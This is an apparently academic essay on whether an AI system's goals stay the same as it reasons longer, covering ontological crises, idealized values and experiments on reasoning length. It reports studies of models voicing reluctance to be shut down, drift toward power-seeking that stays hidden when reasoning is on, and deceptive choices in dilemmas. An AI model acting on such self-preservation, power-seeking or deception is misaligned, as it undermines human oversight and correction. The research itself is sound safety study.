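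Suppose a system stores metal blocks and values heaviness. Its model gives each block a single number for heaviness, and uses it to predict both how hard the block is to push and how much force it exerts on a scale. After more thought, the system works out that this number stands for two different properties. Mass determines how hard a block is to push, while weight, as used here, is the force it exerts on a scale. On the ground, a block's weight in newtons is about 9.8 times its mass in kilograms, so ranking blocks by mass or by weight always gives the same order. In orbit, a block has the same mass but zero weight.

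| Option | Mass | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Small block on the ground | 10 kg | 98 newtons |
| Large block in orbit | 100 kg | 0 newtons |

The system will choose the large block if it now values mass and the small one if it now values weight. Both goals are consistent with all its past choices, so they seem equally good candidates for its old goal.

We could ask the system to choose between the two blocks before it has learned to distinguish mass from weight. It would probably pick the large one, but it would also expect that block to press down hard on a scale, so its choice wouldn't show which property it valued. If we told it that the large block has more mass and no weight, we would be teaching it the distinction, and its answer might be a new decision rather than a sign of what it had wanted before.

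Looking inside the system might help settle whether it valued weight or mass. If it had learned about heaviness only from scales, weight would be the better interpretation. If it had learned equally from scales and from pushing blocks, there may be no fact that favours either interpretation. Suppose it then comes to value mass. One person could say that it kept its goal, and another that it used to value weight and has stopped. The invariance claim would be indeterminate for this system, at least for choices that involve orbit, though a developer whose system only handles blocks on the ground could ignore the problem.

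### Translating the old goal

One reply is that a system can translate its old goal into the terms of its new model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its new model leaves its original goal without a clear meaning. For example, an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, then adopt a quantum model that may not include atoms.

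The agent could avoid such crises if its goal referred only to its sensory inputs, because the possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because we usually want an agent to change the world, and an agent with such a goal may manipulate its inputs instead.

His own method looks for a translation φ from the new model to the old one. For each state *s* of the new model, φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that state *t* of the old model is its counterpart. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of its counterparts:

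U_new(*s*) = Σ_t φ(*t* | *s*) · U_old(*t*).

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction. A good pair of translations lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of each action and about what the agent will sense. He adds up the differences between these predictions and picks the pair with the smallest total.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation his program found in ten runs gave the results below, with square 1 on the left. The last column applies the same translation to the goal of standing on square 3 of the old corridor, which de Blanc doesn't discuss.

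| Square in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well for the right-hand end, because the agent should clearly go to the new right-hand end. Square 3 is more like heaviness, because it used to be both third from the left and second from the right, and in the longer corridor these are different squares. The translation favors the one that is second from the right. That answer is definite, but an agent that had wanted to be third from the left could reasonably say that its goal had changed.

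The metal blocks raise the same problem. If we translate heaviness as mass, the old model makes the right predictions about pushing a block in orbit and the wrong ones about weighing it, and the reverse is true if we translate it as weight. Since the method adds up errors across all the agent's actions and senses, the result could depend on how many ways the agent has of pushing blocks. Having more ways to push them seems a poor reason to conclude that the agent valued mass all along. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

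Taylor's objection is more general. She thinks the choice of how to measure a translation's distortion of the old ontology is more like a preference than something we can settle by reasoning, even though we can always pick some measure and minimise the distortion. Her objection is convincing when the best translations imply different choices in important cases. It matters less when a new model only adds detail to an old one, since the old goal carries over without distortion.

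De Blanc also suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The agent's goal would then be fixed in advance, and the invariance claim would be true of that agent. Nobody does this for a trained network. The network's parameters determine how it will respond when it learns that mass and weight differ, but that doesn't show that the response preserves its old goal.

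### Saying that only a belief changed

Another reply is that the system kept the same goal and only learned more about how to achieve it. If it wanted heavy blocks only to anchor a boat, learning about weight helps it choose better anchors. This explanation works for any change in a subgoal. But if heaviness was the final goal, we would have to find a deeper goal that it served, and there may not be one. We could invent one after the fact, such as "whatever I would value after thinking about it", but every system would keep that goal no matter what it came to want.

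Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can also point out that an intelligent agent with a realistic ontology could still value mass, weight or almost anything else. The blocks example gives no reason to doubt this, but the thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't settle whether the system that valued heaviness had the goal of mass, weight or neither.

### What a better-informed self would want

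The goal of pursuing whatever you would value after more thought resembles a well-known theory of what is good for a person. People often want things because they are mistaken. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because they think it is gin. Many philosophers conclude that what is good for us is what we would want if we knew all the facts and thought clearly.

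Peter Railton's version is based on what a fully informed and clear-thinking you would want you to want in your actual situation. He treats this better-informed self as an adviser because it may have desires that would be no use to you, such as a longing to work on a mathematical problem you could never understand.

We could apply this idea to thinking budgets and say that a system's goal on a small budget is whatever a version of it with a much larger budget would want it to pursue. More thinking would then reveal the system's goal instead of changing it. This assumes that there is only one better-informed version and that we should trust its advice.

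Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. One reason is that our limitations help shape how we value things, so a version of us without them may not be a good guide to what matters to us. Rosati (1995) questions in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* whether one person could take in everything needed to compare very different lives. Someone choosing between becoming a nun and a soldier might need a different character to appreciate each life from the inside, and having one could make it impossible to have the other. These objections are strongest when you have to live with an option to understand it, and matter less for an assistant that compares flights.

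*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises a problem that applies more directly to neural networks. Carlsmith imagines a machine with a slot where programmers have written "maximize paperclips". We can read this machine's goal directly, as we can with a simple chess program. People have no such slot, so under the theory, their values are whatever reflection produces. We then have nothing independent to compare the result with, so we can't check whether reflection preserved their values.

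Different ways of reflecting may also lead to different values. Carlsmith suggests that reading the same books in a different order might leave you with different commitments. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. To an altruist who learns that it would change them too, this looks like brainwashing beforehand, but after reading the novel they would say it had shown them the truth. Carlsmith doubts that the facts settle which view is right, though he allows that all reasonable ways of reflecting might lead to roughly the same values.

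A language model could have the same problem, since it may reason differently each time it answers the same question. Suppose the travel assistant reasons at length 100 times about what makes a flight good, and ends up favouring low fares in 60 runs and short journeys in 40. We can't tell from these runs which of the two it favoured before it started. If it ended up favouring low fares in all 100, that would be better evidence that it favoured them from the start, but it might have come across the same persuasive argument in every run, much as every reader of the novel becomes an egoist.

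### When to act and when to reflect

A system that may revise its values has to decide whether to act on its current values or think about them first. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study this choice using Jeffrey and Bolker's theory of expected utility. In their model, an agent reflects by dividing an action into more specific versions and deciding how much it values each.

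London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. At first the two think whatever one gains, the other loses. After reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange to suit both. London and Mohseni count this as refining their values, but one could equally say that the arborist always wanted seeds and only now noticed how to get them.

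The model requires that an agent's current utility for an action equal the utility it expects to assign after reflection. London and Mohseni call this the Refinement Reflection Principle. Suppose the system that values heaviness assigns a utility of 10 to taking a heavier block. It then considers two versions of this action, taking a block with more mass and taking one with more weight, and thinks they are equally likely. It expects one version to be worth 14 after reflection and the other 6, but it doesn't know which. The average is still 10. If it acts now, it gets 10 on average, but if it reflects first, it can choose the version worth 14.

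London and Mohseni prove that the expected benefit of reflection is positive whenever an agent follows this principle and is uncertain about the result. The theorem doesn't subtract any losses from the thinking itself. In the example, reflection adds 4, so the system should act on its current utilities if those losses would be greater than 4.

The principle allows the system to end up valuing mass at 14 and weight at 6, or the other way round, because both average to 10. It therefore doesn't settle whether reflection finds values that were already there. London and Mohseni describe a limited agent's utilities as part of a complete utility function that covers every detail. If a system already has such a function, thinking only reveals the details, and the invariance claim is true. If it doesn't, the details may depend on how it happens to reflect, as they do in Carlsmith's examples.

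The principle rules out some changes. If the travel assistant expects longer reasoning to make it value commission more, it should already value commission more. A change that the assistant could predict but had not already taken into account would therefore not count as refinement. But by the same rule, an altruist who knows what the novel does to its readers should already be partly an egoist. Most altruists would instead refuse to read the novel, because they don't regard the change as an improvement. So an agent should follow the principle only for kinds of reflection that it trusts, and whether it trusts a kind of reflection may depend on its current values.

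## What experiments with longer and shorter reasoning show, and how each view reads them

Several research teams have compared the choices language models make with more and less reasoning. Longer reasoning made some models less cooperative and others more honest, and it made one express more reluctance about being switched off. The views differ on whether the extra reasoning gave these models information or changed their goals, which amount of reasoning shows a model's own goals, and whether a model has one stable goal.

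### Games in which reasoning reduces cooperation

In a public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 points and chooses whether to keep them or put them into a group project. The experimenter doubles everything in the project and divides it equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so keeping the points earns 50 more, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points instead of 100.

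In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play single rounds of this game, with 100 trials per condition. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a separate reasoning phase, contributed in 96% of trials. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing, it contributed in 33%, and five or six steps were enough for most of the drop.

They also compared models with and without reasoning in two other games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give 100 points to the other, who receives 200. In the dictator game, the model alone decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The table shows each result without reasoning and then with it.

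| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, cooperated | Dictator game, average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 49.6%, 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47.3%, 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, then R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 48.8%, 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off, then on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41.0%, 32.1% |

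Only the Claude row compares one model with itself. The other rows compare different models, whose goals may differ because their developers trained them differently. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also describes reasoning models as free-riders in public goods games. But the invariance claim is about one system with fixed weights, so the relevant evidence is the small fall in Claude's cooperation and the large fall in GPT-4o's when it had to reason in steps.

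One could say that GPT-4o's goal was always to get as many points as possible, and that it needed the reasoning steps to work out that keeping its points would leave it with more. One could also say that its goal was to cooperate until the reasoning replaced that goal with a selfish one.

The dictator game is a better test of the first account because it requires almost no calculation. The prompt tells the model that it will earn whatever it doesn't give away. Without reasoning, Claude gave away 41 points on average, though a player who wanted only points would not have needed to reason to keep them all. With reasoning, it still gave away 32. To say that Claude's goal stayed the same, we would have to say that it had a mixed goal, such as earning points and being fair, and that it balanced the two better after reasoning. But it is hard to say what mistake Claude would then have made by giving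 away 41 points.

DeepSeek's models also don't fit well with the idea that reasoning just makes a model better at earning points. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model part of 100 points, and both get nothing if the model refuses. On average, V3 would accept as little as 10 points, while R1 demanded about 22. In a single round, R1's higher demand could only lose it points, because refusing an offer of 15 leaves it with 0.

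A third account is possible because Li and Shirado's prompts don't specify what the players should aim for. They explain the payoffs and add that everything else is uncertain, including which strategies are preferable. In one trial, GPT-4o's reasoning began by clarifying the objective and ended by considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. Its goal may have been to do what the experiment called for all along, while its conclusion about what that was changed. The same text could also have led it to pursue its own interest, much as a sentence about the company's need for commission might influence the travel assistant.

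An equal-information test could rule out some of these accounts. We could give GPT-4o a table of its earnings for every combination of choices and ask it to answer immediately. If it still contributed in 96% of trials, not knowing the payoffs would not explain its behaviour.

Li and Shirado's repeated games come close to such a test, because the models were told after each round what everyone had chosen and what they had earned. GPT-4o contributed less over ten rounds when it played with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. It may have learned that contributing reduced its earnings, or it may have been contributing only on condition that others did. When o1 played with GPT-4o, it contributed more, which would not serve a goal of maximizing only its earnings in the current round.

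### Cooperation for selfish reasons

A model that cooperates may still be pursuing only its own payoff. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with and without telling them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%.

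Li and Shirado's payoffs show why a selfish player might do this. Suppose that both players would normally keep their points and earn 100 each. Our player considers giving its points away instead, and thinks there is a probability *b* that the other player, being similar, will make the same change. The expected payoff from giving is then

*b* × 200 + (1 − *b*) × 0 = 200*b*,

which is more than 100 when *b* is above 1/2. The player gives its points away only because it expects to gain.

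The models' written reasoning fits this account. Kundu and colleagues found that the models regularly appealed to their own payoffs and rarely to the total for both players, and that their choices matched a formula of this kind more closely when they reasoned longer. This is some of the best evidence that extra reasoning can improve the pursuit of a constant aim. However, it rests on only ten samples per decision, and some models cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Those models may have been responding partly to the mention of similarity.

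These results also raise the question of what counts as better reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected even when the prompt described the other player as 100% similar, and its reasoning tended to include the argument that it had no control over the other player's choice. This is consistent with causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its choice would cause. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what its choice would indicate about the other player. Suppose a model defected after brief reasoning and cooperated after long reasoning because it had switched from causal to evidential decision theory. Its goal of earning points would be the same, but philosophers disagree about whether its reasoning would be better.

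### A model whose drift disappears when it reasons

The games don't show what goals the models started with. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately changed a model, then looked for the change with the model's reasoning switched on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One set of questions tested whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence that its task didn't require.

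The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice and shows, in percentage points, how much less often each gave the acceptable answer. The last column shows how far each version's internal activations moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement in the version trained only on harmful advice.

| Share of harmful advice | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off | Internal reading |
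|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

The drops of about 1 point with reasoning on are too small to distinguish from chance. The model's medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on.

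Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run at 75% harmful training, the fall was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning. The 256-token limit usually cut the model off before it finished, but raising it to 4,096 tokens made no further difference.

Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with filler, 256 tokens of repeated dots. In that run, the fall was 22.9 points with nothing before the answer, 14.9 with the dots and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. The dots reduced the fall by a little under half as much as the model's own reasoning did. This estimate is uncertain, because the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons, and Kaplan added those comparisons after seeing the data.

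If the effect of the dots is real, it can't come from a fact or argument in them. The dots do add to the model's thinking budget, because the network performs some computation on each one. But Kaplan suggests another explanation. The harmful examples were plain questions and answers, so the training may have changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after a reasoning phase. If so, anything that looks like a reasoning phase would partly restore the model's earlier behaviour.

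Kaplan also suggests that deliberation may restore some of the influence of the model's original safety training, which would explain why real reasoning had more effect than dots. A third possibility is that reasoning leaves less room for differences, since it raised the share of acceptable answers in the version trained on correct advice from 84% to 97%. However, this can't account for most of a 30-point fall.

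### What the internal readings add

The internal readings don't show that the model has a goal of gaining power that its answers reveal when it can't reason and conceal when it can. Kaplan took the readings with reasoning switched off, so it is not surprising that they agree with the answers the model gave in that setting. The reading also responds to more than a goal of gaining power, because training on correct advice shifted it without making the model's answers about resources any worse. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift from training on harmful advice.

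To meet the single-variable criterion, researchers would have to edit the model's activations along this direction and check whether its answers change with reasoning on and with reasoning off. If they changed only with reasoning off, the direction would belong to a mechanism for answering directly, not to a goal that guides the model in both settings.

Kaplan checked whether the model reasoned towards a bad answer and then gave a good one. At 75% harmful training, this happened in 6 of 349 replies. That is evidence against deliberate concealment, although a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it will do.

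In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work when doing so would mean losing a raise. The models chose more honestly after reasoning, and their honesty generally increased with the length of the reasoning.

The team then cut off one model's reasoning just before it revealed a decision, and had another model predict the choice from what was left. The predictions were right for about 97% of the texts that led to honest choices, but only 53% of those that led to deceptive ones. The texts were split evenly between the two groups, so the predictions were right about 75% of the time overall. The reasoning contained some information about the choice, but almost half of the deceptive choices followed text that seemed to lead to an honest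 one.

Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers are more stable states of the network, and that generating text moves the network between states until it settles into one of these. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled a new answer or added random noise to the activations, deceptive answers became honest much more often than the reverse. Their proposal would fit the effect of Kaplan's dots.

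However, part of this difference would appear without any special stability. Suppose a model answers every dilemma honestly with a probability of 80%. If we resample its deceptive answers, 80% will become honest, while only 20% of its honest answers will become deceptive if we resample those. The increase in honesty with longer reasoning is harder to explain this way, because the probability of an honest answer changes.

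A realist who defines goals by responses to changed circumstances could say that these models aim at honesty on every reasoning budget and lapse less often when they reason. Taylor could say that reasoning moves them towards honest values they held less firmly at the start. Since rewording a dilemma gives the model no new reason to be honest, the answers that change with the wording look more like lapses. But this argument doesn't cover the answers that stayed deceptive under every change.

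### Whether the short or the long run shows the model's own goals

Kaplan says that the results with reasoning off are the ones that show what training did. This seems right for the fine-tuning on harmful advice, but earlier training also shaped how the model behaves after it reasons. Kaplan's point alone therefore doesn't make the answers without reasoning a better guide to the model's goals.

Longer reasoning has also had the opposite effect on answers about safety. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models how they felt about being switched off, for example to make way for a better AI assistant. The share of answers in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other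 safety tests showed little or no clear trend.

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to say it had no sense of self-preservation. After long reasoning, it often described a reluctance to stop operating and asked whether this reluctance was real or simulated.

Judging a model by whichever setting gives the more worrying answers is sensible for a developer, who has to prepare for both, but it doesn't show which goals the model has. Many people would judge this way, and say that Qwen's true goals appear when it can't reason and Sonnet 4's appear when it reasons at length. These conclusions don't settle the question because they treat reasoning as a disguise in one case and as a source of insight in the other. If short runs are authoritative, Qwen's drift reflects its real goals and Sonnet 4's reluctance was a product of its reasoning. If long runs are authoritative, Sonnet 4's reluctance reflects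 its real goals and Qwen's drift was a product of not being able to reason.

On the theory that a system's goals are what its better-informed self would want it to pursue, longer runs are better evidence of a model's goals, as long as reasoning improves its judgement. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning doesn't always improve judgement, even on questions with a correct answer. In one task, the model read that someone had an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant mathematics, and had to say how many fruits the person had. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer.

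In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, they depended more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Showing the model some other students' grades largely corrected this. A model that reasons at length about being switched off might similarly give too much weight to whatever it happens to write about, but there are no known correct answers to check against.

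Short runs could be misleading for a different reason. Sonnet 4's denial that it has any sense of self-preservation might just be a phrase it learned in training. We could test this by changing the circumstances at both reasoning lengths, for example by saying that the new assistant is worse for users, or that the shutdown will last only an hour. If the short answers stayed the same whatever we changed while the long ones varied sensibly, the short answers would look like a habit and would tell us little about what the model is trying to achieve.

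Interpretivists look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of the model's behavior across all reasoning budgets, so they don't have to choose one budget as authoritative. Judged by description length, the case for separate goals is much stronger for Qwen than for Sonnet 4. With equal numbers of answers at the two settings, recording each setting's rate separately would save about 160 bits per 1,000 answers for Qwen at 75% harmful training, but only about 12 for Sonnet 4. An interpretivist could therefore treat Sonnet 4 as having the same mixed attitude to being switched off at both settings, unless the content of its reasoning revealed a clearer pattern.

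### Values in short and long answers

Asking which reasoning budget shows a model's own goals assumes that at least one budget shows something stable. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, give some reason to doubt this. They varied the length of the visible answer, not the length of the reasoning before it, in five families of small models.

For the short answers, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The dataset links each action to values such as honesty or privacy, so Nair and Wang could estimate how strongly the model preferred each of 301 values. For the long answers, they asked the model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with the values it preferred most, and scored each value by how early it appeared. Scores from the short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Among the long answers, scores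 from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with scores from 5.

Taylor could see this as a sign that a model's values depend on how long it has been writing. But the model also has a different task in each test. Someone might choose to tell the truth mainly because they value honesty, yet begin a list of arguments with a point about friendship because it is easier to explain.

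A weak correlation can also come from noisy measurements. If two tests have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, meaning the share of the variation in each test's scores that isn't noise, and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂).

If short and long answers each had a reliability of 0.5, a model with exactly the same values in both would show a correlation of only 0.5. Nair and Wang repeated the long answers ten times and found that OLMo-7B, which had one of the weakest correlations between short and long answers, was inconsistent even at a fixed length. The results show that a short test predicts these models' long answers badly, but they don't show that length changed the models' values.

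### Systematic and scattered errors

If a model had a stable goal that its developers didn't intend, we might expect it to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same task many times. They divided the error into bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the target, and variance, or how much the answers differ from each other. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

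A simplified version for the travel assistant shows how this works. Suppose its target is to recommend the cheapest flight, and we score each run 1 if it does and 0 if it recommends the flight that pays commission. If it meets the target in a proportion *p* of runs, then

average squared error = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*.

The first term in the sum is the squared bias and the second is the variance, so the error-incoherence is *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*. If the assistant recommends the commission flight in 90% of runs, *p* is 0.1 and its errors are mostly systematic.

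If we take commission as the target instead, the same recommendations have an error-incoherence of 0.9, so the assistant's few errors are mostly scattered. Hägele and colleagues say that bias is defined only relative to a target, and they used tasks with clear targets, such as science questions and programming problems. Their measure can show whether a model consistently misses a target, but someone has to choose the target first.

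In the experiments, errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer. This held even between long and short runs on the same question, where accuracy was similar in both groups. But setting a larger reasoning budget made the errors of most models slightly less scattered, with the exception of Claude Sonnet 4.

These findings are compatible, because the models in the first comparison set the length of their own reasoning. A model that is unsure about a question may both reason for longer and give more varied answers. Only the second comparison is relevant to the invariance claim, because it changes the thinking budget. It shows no sign that a larger budget usually makes a model's aims less stable.

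Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will often fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. Scattered errors are weak evidence for this, because a model can have a fixed goal and make different mistakes in pursuing it, just as a programmer trying to fix a bug may fail in ten different ways. One of their own experiments shows something similar in networks trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The team interprets this to mean that the networks learned the objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

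The answers would also be scattered if each run settled on a definite goal but different runs settled on different ones, as the travel assistant's might. We could test for this by stopping a run halfway and continuing it many times from that point. If the continuations agreed much more than fresh runs do, the run had probably settled on something by then.

Yuan and colleagues made a model give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. In cases where the model chose differently with and without reasoning, it usually stayed with an honest answer for more sentences in a row than with a deceptive one. The honest stretches also tended to get longer as the reasoning went on. This suggests that in some runs the model settles on an answer to a dilemma, though that is much less than having a stable goal.

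### Results that would favour one view

Every view is compatible with a model choosing differently after longer reasoning. A defender of the invariance claim can say that the model calculated better, Taylor can say that its values changed, and an interpretivist can wait to see which description works best. If the model makes the same choice after longer reasoning, that doesn't show which view is right either, because the model may have the same goal at both reasoning lengths or may give the same trained answer without having a goal.

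Experiments that change more than the amount of reasoning could be more informative. If GPT-4o stopped contributing to the public goods game as soon as it was given the table of its earnings, even with no reasoning, that would support the view that it had one aim and had lacked information. If the table made no difference, it would be more likely that its aim had changed.

We could also copy the reasoning from one run into another, after removing any facts that the second run lacked. If the model adopted the first run's preferences, and still applied them to choices the text hadn't mentioned after we removed it, this would support Taylor's view that thinking can alter values. If the preferences disappeared with the text, the model may only have been following the text. Kaplan found that real reasoning had more effect than dots, so the content probably matters, but this doesn't show whether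 it works by informing the model, persuading it or reminding it of its earlier training.

Kaplan proposes testing the role of the reasoning phase directly by training on the same harmful medical answers with reasoning added to the examples. If the model then gave self-interested answers even with reasoning on, the original result would have come mainly from a mismatch between the training examples and the test, not from deliberation restoring the model's better values. If reasoning still hid the change, it would be more plausible that deliberation brings back the earlier safety training.

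For a realist who identifies goals with internal states, the most important result would be finding a variable that met the single-variable criterion. An interpretivist could accept this as useful evidence about how the model will behave, but would deny that it settles what the model's goal is if another interpretation still made better sense of the model's choices. The two would then disagree about whether the goal had changed, even though they agreed about everything the model does.
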